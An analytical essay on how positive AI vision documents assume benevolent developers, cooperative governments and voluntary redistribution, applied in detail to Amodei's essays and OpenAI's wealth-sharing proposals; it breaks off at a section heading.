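# What positive AI vision documents assume about who controls the technology

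## What these documents are and how to find an assumption they leave unsaid

A vision document describes a desirable future with advanced artificial intelligence. These documents include essays by the heads of AI companies, workshop reports, government strategies, year-by-year scenarios and novels. In a typical one, most diseases can be prevented or cured, machines do much of the work and nearly everyone is richer than today. Many authors expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

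Such a future must have a controller, meaning whoever can decide what developers train the most capable AI systems to do, who may use those systems and when to switch them off. The controller could be a company, a government, a small group of people or, in some fiction, the machines themselves. An author can describe a future society's hospitals, incomes and leisure in detail without saying who made these decisions or why they made them so well.

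### Why people write them

The most obvious motive for writing these documents is to give readers something to hope for and work towards. Another is to raise money. According to Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the AI industry's manifestos, an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment may have "no choice but to promise paradise".

Promises about a technology can also affect how it develops. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), which compares two essays by heads of AI companies, draws on research into how expectations shape technology. When people with standing promise a technology, investors put in money, skilled workers join and officials take the field seriously, which makes the promise more likely to come true. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) similarly argues that stories about AI in general influence how engineers design it, how people use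 it and how governments regulate it.

Barkett accepts that self-interest helps explain the company essays, since talk of an inevitable future keeps the company's valuation up and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. But Barkett thinks this explanation is incomplete, because an essay about the fate of civilisation also helps create the role of authorised steward of the technology, which its author then fills. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays are only marketing, but they would leave most of the problem in place if the essays help produce a company's authority.

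### How a picture of the future makes authority look natural

Sociologists of science use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a future that many people share and that institutions keep in circulation. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined it in 2009 to describe how national science and technology programmes reflect an idea of what the nation is. Much of the early work concerned nuclear power. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect science and technology to bring about. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) reviewed 306 articles that use the concept and pointed out that the newer definition covers companies, social movements and professional societies as well as nations.

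The concept is useful here because an imaginary can keep people from questioning who holds power. A reader of the sentence "When the company's AI has cured cancer, we will all live longer" may doubt the cure or its date. The reader will find it much harder to doubt that the company owns the AI, because the sentence assumes this while making a claim about longer lives. If people regarded as experts repeat the picture often enough, the company's ownership comes to seem like a given.

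In Barkett's more general account, a picture of a good future carries a judgement about how people ought to live, so whoever is building that future appears to act for humanity and not for a firm. The speaker's standing adds weight, since the same essay from an anonymous blogger would have little effect. Over time people stop seeing the picture as one possibility among several. They stop considering a slower pace of development, or different institutions in charge, even though nobody has argued against either.

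An imaginary is by definition held by many people, so a single essay is not yet one. Barkett borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future that the people closest to a technology put forward in public and that others may or may not take up. Barkett's method is close reading, which can show how a text presents authority but not whether it persuaded readers.

### Three assumptions about control

Three assumptions do much of the unseen work in these futures.

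- The benevolent-developer assumption: one controller, or a few, will use the most capable AI for the general good without anyone making them do so.
- The cooperative-government assumption: governments will pass and enforce the rules the future needs, or will reach and keep agreements with each other. A domestic law and a treaty can fail for quite different reasons, so it makes sense to note them separately.
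- The voluntary-redistribution assumption: those who gain from AI will share the gains without legal compulsion. A proposed tax counts under cooperative government instead, because a legislature has to pass it and officials have to collect it.

A vision can depend on an assumption that its author never states. A reader can check for this with the negation test. The reader supposes that the assumption is false, keeps the rest of the document unchanged, and asks whether the described future still follows. If it does not, the document depends on the assumption. Teachers of critical reasoning use the same test to find an argument's missing premise.

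The result depends on what one assumes in place of a benevolent developer. The substitute here is an ordinary company, which serves its owners and obeys the law when it has to. Hardly any future would survive a malicious developer with a superintelligence, so a test that assumed one would show that nearly every document depends on benevolence, and readers could not use it to tell the documents apart.

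### The test on an invented example

Imagine a two-sentence essay: "By 2045 an AI belonging to one firm has found cures for most diseases. People in every country live in good health to a hundred."

If the developer sets its AI to do whatever earns the most, the AI will still find treatments for many cancers, because patients and insurers in rich countries pay for them. The firm has far less reason to work on sleeping sickness, whose sufferers are mostly poor, and it may find that designing advertisements is more profitable than any kind of medicine. The AI will produce some cures, but good health "in every country" no longer follows.

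Now suppose the firm is completely generous but governments do not cooperate. At home, the drug regulator might lack the staff to check thousands of new medicines, or the legislature might never fund the clinics needed to provide them. Abroad, the firm's own government might ban exports to keep an advantage over rival countries, or foreign governments might refuse a medicine because they are not allowed to examine how it works. Either kind of failure would stop the cures from reaching everyone.

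For redistribution, suppose the firm works on every disease and governments approve the results, but the firm keeps every gain that the law lets it keep. It sets each price where revenue is highest, and the poorest patients go without treatment. Voluntary redistribution therefore differs from developer benevolence. A firm can choose its research for the good of humanity and still charge all it can for the results, or it could use its AI for advertising and give the profits away.

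So the essay depends on all three assumptions, and its author mentions none. Small additions would change which assumptions it depends on. If a dozen firms had equally good AI and competed to treat every disease cheaply, patients would no longer rely on any one firm's goodwill. If the author proposed taxing the firm to buy medicines for poor countries, the future described would no longer depend on voluntary sharing, but it would depend more on government, since legislators would have to pass the tax and keep it despite the firm's lobbying. Because removing one assumption often makes a document depend more on another, each document needs the test three times, once for each assumption.

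### Four codes

Each assumption in each document gets one of four codes. The first step is to suppose the assumption is false and check whether the future described in the document could still happen. If it could, the assumption is coded as not needed, even if the author mentions it. If it could not, the code depends on what the author wrote.

| Code | When it applies | What the author of the invented essay might write about the firm |
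|---|---|---|
| Left unsaid | The future depends on the assumption, and the author does not mention it | Nothing |
| Stated as a condition | The future depends on the assumption, and the author names it without giving reasons to expect it | "Provided the firm puts patients before profit..." |
| Argued for | The future depends on the assumption, and the author gives reasons to expect it | "The founders have given away their shares, and the firm has twice turned down more profitable work" |
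| Not needed | The future follows even if the assumption is false | "A dozen firms compete to sell every cure at cost" |

"Argued for" means that the author gives reasons, though they may be poor ones. "Left unsaid" is not always a criticism. A novelist doesn't have to offer a theory of government, but a ministry that uses a vision to justify a request for money should explain more to its readers.

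The test is biased in favour of vague documents. One that promises only that "medicine will improve" depends on almost nothing, while one that sets out incomes, institutions and dates gives a critic much more to challenge. A document with few dependencies may therefore be robust, or it may just say little. The codes also involve judgement, especially in separating a condition from an argument, and two careful readers could code the same case differently.

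### The twenty documents

The comparison covers five kinds of text.

- Seven texts come from AI companies and their leaders. They include *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI (September 2024), *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (October 2024) and *Personal Superintelligence* by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (July 2025). The group also takes in further writing by Amodei and OpenAI's proposals for sharing the wealth, which run from 2021 to 2026.
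- One is a scenario plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It bears on a handover, a deliberate transfer of control over society's direction from humans to AI systems.
- Four come from foresight workshops, whose organisers ask participants to imagine a future under rules laid down beforehand.
- Four are national strategies, from the United States, China, Britain and India.
- Four are works of utopian fiction.

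Axios counted 622 words in Zuckerberg's text, 1,132 in Altman's and 14,700 in Amodei's. A writer with 622 words has to leave most things out, so an omission from a short text is weaker evidence of an oversight than an omission from a long one.

This set of documents is hand-picked to compare authors who sell AI, regulate it, forecast it or invent worlds for a living, and who therefore have different stakes in it. It is not a random sample, and the seven company texts are not independent opinions, since some share an author or an employer. Any count, such as "nine of twenty", therefore describes only these documents. Counts leave out any document whose text is unavailable, and a note marks each omission where it occurs.

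### The objection from economics

Economists had a version of this argument long before AI. It goes back to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who published an essay on just taxation in 1896. He wanted public spending to meet the standard of a voluntary purchase, in which nobody pays more than they think the thing is worth. Thomas (2023) explains the reasoning in *Knut Wicksell*. If a public project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way to divide the cost that leaves everyone better off, so everyone can vote for it. If no division wins everyone's consent, the project is probably not worth the money.

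In a made-up example, a bridge costs 90, and three citizens value it at 60, 40 and 20, a total of 120. If each pays 30, the third citizen pays more than the 20 the bridge is worth to them and votes against it, but the other two can form a majority and build it at the third's expense. If they pay 45, 30 and 15 instead, all three gain, so all three agree. If the bridge cost 150, no division of the cost could satisfy everyone.

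Wicksell was willing to settle for near-unanimity in practice. He did not assume that a wise state would find the right answer unprompted, which is the important point here. Thomas reports that the dangers Wicksell listed included an executive with private motives and the excessive influence of the wealthy over the process for approving taxes. Both complicate any vision in which parliament taxes the owners of AI, because those owners would be among the wealthiest people in the country. Wicksell was not hostile to government, and expected the state to take on more tasks once citizens could be sure they were not overpaying. He also favoured heavy inheritance taxes to even out opportunity.

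The American economist James Buchanan came across Wicksell's book by chance in a Chicago library in 1948 and translated part of it. He returned to that discovery in his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (Buchanan, 1986). Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes Buchanan's summary of Wicksell's message that economists should stop giving advice "as if they were employed by a benevolent despot" and look at the structure within which people make political decisions. Buchanan asked colleagues to "postulate some model of the state, of politics" before they analysed any policy (quoted in UBS's *Who was James Buchanan?*).

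The foreword to *The Power to Tax*, which Econlib publishes online, distinguishes two assumptions in the phrase "benevolent despot." "Despot" refers to the neglect of political constraints, as though whoever makes policy could simply carry it out. "Benevolent" refers to the belief that policymakers want only to do good, and that they understand "good" as the adviser does. A vision document can make either assumption without the other. For example, an author may accept that politicians are self-interested and still write as if a signed treaty would enforce itself.

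Buchanan claimed only that people in office respond to their own interests much as people in markets do. He denied imputing "evil or malicious motives" to them, in a lecture passage that *The Nobel Prize* (2008), a blog on the economics laureates, reproduces. One consequence, according to the *Award ceremony speech*, is that a government that steps in to correct a market failure may create a policy failure just as serious.

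In AI, Buchanan's objection is stronger against trusting firms than against trusting governments. The economists he criticised supposed that government officials were public-spirited, but they never supposed this of companies. The benevolent-developer assumption extends that trust to a private firm.

Buchanan's remedy was to improve the rules. Vanberg explains it with Buchanan's comparison to poker, in which players agree on what game they are playing before they choose how to play their hands. Advice to one player helps that player, but better rules can help everyone, including players who don't care what anyone else wins. A vision document would apply this remedy by describing arrangements under which an ordinary, self-interested controller still produces the good result. Such a document would be coded "not needed".

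### Describing the goal first

Some economists reject Buchanan's demand. The blog post *What should public service economists do?* quotes Milton Friedman's view that an economist should prescribe what ought to be done "politics aside" and leave others to predict what is politically feasible. Advisers who offer only what they expect politicians to accept may never mention the best policy, and then nobody campaigns for it.

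Philosophers have a more developed form of this reply. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked out principles for a society assuming full compliance, meaning that everyone accepts the principles and does their part to uphold them. Rawls knew that real people fall short, but he thought that without some account of a just society, we have no systematic way to tell which departures from it are worst or which reforms to make first. Philosophers call this first stage ideal theory, and questions about punishment and civil disobedience come after it. On this view, an author who describes a good future with AI is entitled to settle what is worth wanting before asking who will comply.

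The reply is sound for a vision that only describes a goal, but not for one that recommends policy to this year's parliament, because a policy that is best under full compliance may be a bad one without it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome fails, meeting all the others can make matters worse. For example, leaving the most capable AI with a single careful firm might be the safest arrangement if the firm is benevolent, and among the most dangerous if it is not.

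Rawls also required a just society to be stable, meaning that people who grew up under its institutions would come to support them. An author who borrows the defence therefore needs some reason to think that a controller who behaves well in the first year will still want to in the thirtieth.

A document can set the political problem aside openly. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers what would give life meaning once AI had made human labour obsolete. The web page that introduced the book opens with the supposition that we develop superintelligence safely, "govern it well" and make good use of the wealth it unlocks. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes the same starting point, a world in which humans have already met the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. In the terms above, good control is a stated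 condition. Bostrom does not predict that it will hold, and his question about meaning does not require him to.

On the book's current page, Bostrom instead supposes that we develop superintelligence "safely and ethically". This wording still sets a condition on how people build the technology but no longer mentions governing it.

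## Amodei's essays and the coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into that period, ending most cancers, curing most mental illness and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

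The essay's first three sections, on health, the mind and poverty, hardly mention who owns the datacentre. The fourth, on peace and governance, discusses who controls the systems.

### The coalition, step by step

Amodei opens that section by saying he thinks AI will improve health more or less by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. His current guess at the best response is an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a paper then forthcoming from RAND, the American policy research institute.

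In the first stage of Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, even a temporary one. It secures the supply chain, builds quickly and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. At this point private companies hold the systems, and governments decide mainly what may cross their borders. Amodei says the plan needs close cooperation between companies and governments, but he does not say whose decision stands if they disagree.

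Next, the coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. At this stage, armed forces would hold some of the most capable systems, or companies would run the systems for them. The essay describes no new check on how the armed forces use these systems. Elections and courts would still restrain each member state, but they make it accountable to its own citizens, not to people abroad.

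In Amodei's proposal, the coalition would offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He writes of distributing the benefits, not the systems themselves, so a country that joined the coalition and later quarrelled with it could presumably lose access to those benefits.

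Countries that refuse become increasingly isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes this will lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Finally, the coalition would influence politics inside other countries by providing information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. Amodei imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. Whoever ran this service could reach the citizens of any country without their government's consent. Amodei thinks the coalition probably would not need to spread propaganda, but the coalition itself would decide whether to refrain.

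Amodei suggests that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights, which might help hold the coalition's governments accountable. Researchers could check the AI for hidden bias by studying how developers trained it and by looking inside it. But the governments being monitored would have to install these systems, and someone would have to train them. Amodei calls his ideas for improving democracy "somewhat vague" and possibly too utopian.

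If the coalition's governments served only their own citizens and its companies only their owners, as the negation test supposes, they would still have reason to seek a lead in AI and military superiority. Much of their reason to share AI's benefits would also remain, because Amodei proposes sharing them in exchange for other countries' support. But a country whose support is worth little would get little, however poor its people. The incentive to share also weakens as the strategy succeeds. Once the last rival has given in, the coalition no longer needs anyone's support, and the future Amodei describes depends on its goodwill.

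The strategy has supporters outside the AI companies. Two months after the essay appeared, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. One of them, Jason Matheny, was head of RAND, so their argument is not entirely independent of the essay's.

### Who gives people an income

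In the fifth section, Amodei assumes all of this has gone well and asks how people will live once AI does most of the work. He expects humans to keep their jobs at first, because if AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and produce far more. He thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds, and that society will then need a different kind of economy.

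Amodei mentions several possibilities, including a large universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. Another possibility is an economy of AI systems that give resources to humans based on what the systems think is worth rewarding, with that judgement "ultimately derived from human values".

Whoever controls the AI systems would choose whose values to use, train the systems on them and decide whether to retrain them when people complained. With a basic income, a legislature sets the amount and voters can replace the legislature. Here Amodei names nobody who could overrule the systems, so a person the systems rated undeserving would have no obvious way to appeal. The arrangement comes close to handing economic policy over to an AI, which seems inconsistent with his remark two sections earlier that governments should not do this even if the AI could do the job.

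Amodei gives the idea one sentence and says that all the options have "tons of possible problems", so it would be unfair to read it as a plan. But he does not say who would pay for the basic income either. He leaves the whole question to a later "societal conversation", and how well that conversation went would depend on who owned the systems by then.

### The argument from *The Player of Games*

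Amodei closes with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. Its hero comes from the Culture, a free and rich society largely run by benevolent machines, and visits a cruel empire that chooses its leaders through a game. The game is so complex that people's politics show in how they play. The hero beats the emperor, which Amodei takes as an illustration that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a society hostile to them.

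Amodei also argues that many small moral judgements together lead to democracy and the rule of law, if not inevitably then as a "statistical tendency". His example is that most people agree children should not die of preventable diseases, and from there can easily agree that this applies to everyone's children and that people should work together to save them.

The novel cannot support this claim, because Banks decided who won. The argument about shared intuitions is better, but it concerns what people come to believe when they are free to argue, and a ruler with an army of drones does not have to persuade anyone. Amodei makes much the same point in his governance section, which is why he wants the coalition to have military superiority. The two passages are consistent if the coalition's job is to hold off force long enough for persuasion to work. In that case, the good outcome depends on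 the people who control the coalition's weapons as well as on the appeal of its values.

### Barkett's comparison with Altman

Barkett analyzed the essay alongside Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published a few weeks earlier, using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that also looks at what a text leaves out. Barkett examined each essay separately, then looked for features they share despite their different lengths and styles, and found four "rhetorical operations" in both.

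- Self-exemption: the author rejects the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast the defeat of most diseases.
- Teleological naturalisation: the author presents AI as the next stage of a process already under way. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy.
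- Qualified acknowledgement: the author admits a risk and continues as if it changed nothing. Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", a line that Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) also picked out, and returns to the benefits.
- Implicit indispensability: the author describes a future that people cannot reach without companies like his, and does not present his company as a business with something to gain.

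The last operation bears most directly on control. Barkett identifies three ways the essays carry it out. The word "we" shifts between humanity and the company, the world's problems appear to require exactly what the company makes, and the authors name no alternative. In the governance section of Amodei's essay, for example, "we" means citizens in general when the task is to fight for democracy, but can only mean developers when the task is to "design and build AI in the right way."

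One difficulty with Barkett's reading is that Amodei says near the start that the basic development of AI seems inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. If so, the world will get AI with or without Anthropic. Amodei can still imply that the world needs careful companies to get AI safely, but that claim is narrower than the one Barkett attributes to him, and it is very close to the benevolent-developer assumption.

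Barkett argues that the two essays resemble each other partly because the companies are in the same position, since competitors would normally try to sound different. But comparing two texts published weeks apart is not enough to rule out imitation or shared market pressure, and Barkett accepts that both of these may have contributed. The study includes no company that wrote a different kind of essay and no evidence about readers. Barkett suggests looking at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

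### Checking the quotations

Some of Barkett's quotations and counts do not match Amodei's essay. Two of the errors are trivial. Barkett quotes the phrase "quasi-religious", but Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms". Barkett also counts two uses of the name Anthropic, but there are four, counting the acknowledgements. Barkett gives two dates for Altman's essay, October and 23 September 2024, and Axios confirms the September date.

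Barkett also misreports Amodei's estimates in ways that affect the argument. Barkett puts "maybe 1000x" in quotation marks as one of Amodei's estimates of how far AI could speed up biology, but the phrase does not appear in Amodei's essay. Amodei says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, a speed-up of 100 to 200 times. In the same sentence he says he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year. Barkett omits this scepticism, then treats the range of numbers as evidence that Amodei's hedges make no difference to his claims.

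Amodei offers "eternal 1991" as an optimistic possibility, shortly after saying that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely", but Barkett similarly reads it as a forecast of permanent victory. The charge of conceding risks and then ignoring them therefore fits Altman better than Amodei. The finding about indispensability does not depend on any of these passages.

### The reply that the essay is conditional

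Amodei's defenders can answer much of this by pointing out that he is describing a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He also leaves "unaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, to discussions of risk. Bostrom sets the political problem aside in much the same way.

This is a good defence of the sections on medicine, which mostly describe what AI could do, but a weaker one of the coalition, because Amodei recommends it as a policy and governments would have to start on it before anyone knew whether everything would go right.

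The policy might even make the condition less likely to hold. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. If the United States and China race to build AI that matches humans in general ability, he writes, "the only winners will be machines". On this view, rushing competitors lose control of what they build, so a coalition gains nothing by winning the race. Part of the disagreement is about whether to fear uncontrolled AI more than a dictatorship that controls AI.

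### What changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turns to the risks he had set aside. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile, whether terrorists could use them, whether someone could use them to seize power, and how they would affect the economy.

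Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and AI companies. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to include AI companies. They control datacentres, train the best models and know most about using them, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least look suspicious.

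Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can deal with this. He wants outsiders to watch AI companies carefully. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda for themselves. Such promises are voluntary unless a law or the company's own constitution gives someone the power to enforce them.

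Amodei is also more worried about the coalition's governments than he was in 2024. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI needs very few operators, so a democratic government could also use it to avoid such refusals. Amodei would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He would accept autonomous weapons only with great caution, perhaps with oversight from branches of government other than the executive. These proposals add some of the checks missing from the 2024 plan.

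Amodei later describes the coalition in harsher terms. He writes that predominance in AI would let the United States and its democratic allies defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He does not repeat in this passage the offer to share the benefits with countries that join.

### Concentrated wealth

The new essay also covers who ends up with the money in far more detail. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP. Amodei calculates that the same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote the essay.

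He expects AI to produce much larger fortunes. By his figures, the world's labour is worth about $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labour at 20% of the human cost and took a quarter of the market would earn 5% of that total, or $3 trillion a year. He imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses earning about that much and being worth about $30 trillion, with some personal fortunes "well into the trillions".

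Amodei's concern is political as much as economic. Governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy needs their work. If AI removes that need, a few very rich people could end up controlling policy.

Amodei says the wealthy have an obligation to help. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. He points out that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a similar obligation, and complains that many rich people in technology now regard philanthropy as useless or fraudulent. But he thinks a problem this large will ultimately need government action, and he proposes progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies.

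### From the assumptions to the policies

Each of Amodei's main policies follows from a judgement about who will behave well and who will not.

Amodei supports export controls because he trusts China's government less than any other holder of powerful AI. He thinks a country in the lead could use its AI to build better AI, which would make it very hard to catch. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck. Withholding them from China would delay it by a few years at most, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully.

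An ordinary American company with a two-year lead over China would still have American competitors, and it would probably use the time to beat them rather than to develop AI more carefully. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. His case for export controls thus depends partly on that framework, because export controls alone would preserve the lead without getting companies to use it for taking more care.

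In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* made the strategy a company position. It calls for tighter export controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. The company thinks the two measures together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. It cites an estimate that with stronger controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

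Anthropic sets out two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which Chinese laboratories are close behind or ahead. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions. The comparison is useful, but it does not show how American companies would use a long lead while still competing with each other. The measures Anthropic favours would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial reason to support them whether or not its argument is right.

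*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's second essay, starts from his view of the danger. It argues that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless and only international cooperation will do. Amodei had argued that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, because nobody could enforce an agreement. The reply therefore relies on governments cooperating with each other, while Amodei relies on companies and governments in democracies using their lead well. He makes one exception, for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want a terrorist to start a plague.

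Amodei supports transparency laws because he partly distrusts AI companies. He describes filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons. In some models, these filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users, which a competitor could save by leaving them out. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma that no company can solve voluntarily, which sounds like an argument for a law requiring the filters.

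Amodei would start with disclosure, however, because he thinks badly designed rules waste effort and provoke a backlash. He supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose their safety practices and exempt those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He thinks it may soon be time for a law specifically on biological weapons. Until one passes, he says, companies don't have to keep their filters, so this part of the plan still relies on them choosing to do so.

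Amodei proposes taxing AI wealth because he doubts that the rich will give enough away. This shifts responsibility to legislators, whom he also expects the rich to influence. Wicksell had the same fear about taxes in 1896. Amodei responds by appealing to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they refuse to support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Buchanan would probably have preferred this to an appeal to conscience. The warning works only if billionaires believe it, and Amodei himself reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because so much money is at stake.

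### The codes for both essays

An author counts as stating an assumption only if they say who must do what. A general proviso such as "if everything goes right" does not count, because it would cover every assumption at once.

| Assumption | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Stated as a condition: AI companies "will need to do their part" | Argued for: Anthropic already accepts costs for safety, though some other companies do not |
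| Cooperative government, at home | Argued for: rich democracies respond to their citizens, who will demand the new treatments | Argued for: the public is worried, and two American states have passed transparency laws |
| Cooperative government, abroad | Argued for: the carrot and the stick give other countries reasons to join | Stated as a condition: the allies must achieve predominance, and the world needs a taboo on the worst uses |
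| Voluntary redistribution | Stated as a condition: poor countries need help from philanthropy and AI developers | Argued for: the founders' pledges and the example of earlier industrialists |

Two of these codings could have gone the other way. The assumption in the 2024 essay that developers are benevolent could be coded as unstated, since Amodei never considers what happens if a company does not do its part. He did not explicitly raise the possibility that a company might use its AI to gain power, or that a democratic government might use AI against its own citizens, until 2026.

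The 2026 essay could be coded as not needing voluntary redistribution, because a tax would redistribute money within a country. But an American tax would not by itself send anything to sub-Saharan Africa, where the 2024 essay hoped incomes would equal China's, and the coalition no longer promises to share.

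## OpenAI's plans for sharing the wealth, 2021 to 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote about taxation from the start, while Amodei came to it only in his second essay. Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, proposed a specific tax and calculated how much it would pay each American adult. His next essay on the future, *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), proposes no tax. OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a 13-page policy paper.

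### The American Equity Fund

Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" is named after the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing getting cheaper at that rate. He thinks AI could make this happen because labour makes up much of the cost of most things, and machines will do that labour.

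Altman does not think cheap goods will be enough. He expects power to shift from labour to capital as software takes over work, and warns that "if public policy doesn't adapt accordingly, most people will end up worse off". Taxes on wages cannot solve this for long if wages are a shrinking part of the economy. He would therefore tax companies and land, where he expects most of the wealth to end up.

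Every company above a certain size would give 2.5% of its market value each year to an American Equity Fund, paid in its own shares, which it could issue for the purpose. Owners of private land would pay the fund 2.5% of the land's value each year in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and the cash to every adult citizen, to use as they liked.

Altman prefers shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad. He also thinks citizens who own part of a company will want it to do well.

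Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each new issue shrinks their portion. After ten years of the tax, a company's original owners would hold about 78% of it, and after 27 years about half. Because shares usually carry votes, the tax could in principle transfer control as well as money, but Altman does not discuss the votes. Many citizens would probably sell their shares. Some technology founders also hold special shares with extra votes, so they could still run a company that the public mostly owned.

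### Recomputing the payment

Altman estimated that after a decade the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year. He assumed that the value of American companies and land would double in that time, then took off 15% because a yearly tax makes an asset less attractive to own.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
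| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

The arithmetic holds up, and the small difference is rounding. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling, without which each adult would get $6,800.

Even the full $3.4 trillion would cover only a little over a quarter of American workers' pay, which Prospect, a British magazine, put at almost $12 trillion for 2024.

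### If a few firms hold most of the value

The tax is a flat percentage, so it raises the same amount from $100 trillion of company value whether that value belongs to five firms or five thousand. It might raise slightly more if the value is concentrated in a few large firms, because small companies are exempt. Concentration becomes a problem if those few firms can avoid paying.

Seven technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, were together worth over $15 trillion in May 2025, according to the Milken Institute's *Strengthening Private Markets* (2025). Siblis Research, a financial data firm, valued the whole American stock market at $62.8 trillion that year, so the seven made up about 24% of it. If companies with that share of the market escaped Altman's tax, the yearly payment would fall by about $2,000, to roughly $11,600.

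If AI raised their share to 80%, the payment would fall to $6,800, and three-quarters of that would come from land. A plan to share the wealth from AI would then mostly tax landowners.

Altman anticipated some forms of avoidance. A company that moved abroad would still owe tax if it earned enough of its revenue in America, and a large private company could build up a tax debt in shares until it went public. But these rules wouldn't prevent a company from lobbying Congress to reject the tax or reduce its rate. A company worth $10 trillion would owe $250 billion in shares every year. Cutting the rate from 2.5% to 2% would save its shareholders $50 billion a year, so they would still gain if the company spent billions on lobbying to get the cut.

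Concentration makes such lobbying easier to organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. When thousands of companies would benefit from a tax cut, each is tempted to leave the campaigning to the others, but when there are only five, each knows that its own effort matters.

The essay's main political safeguard is meant to restrain voters. Altman worries that citizens will keep voting themselves larger payments, so he suggests a constitutional amendment that limits the tax. If the amendment set a minimum rate as well as a maximum, it would also protect the fund from the companies. But three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment to the American constitution, so passing one would take far more political cooperation than passing an ordinary tax.

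### *The Intelligence Age* and the word "we"

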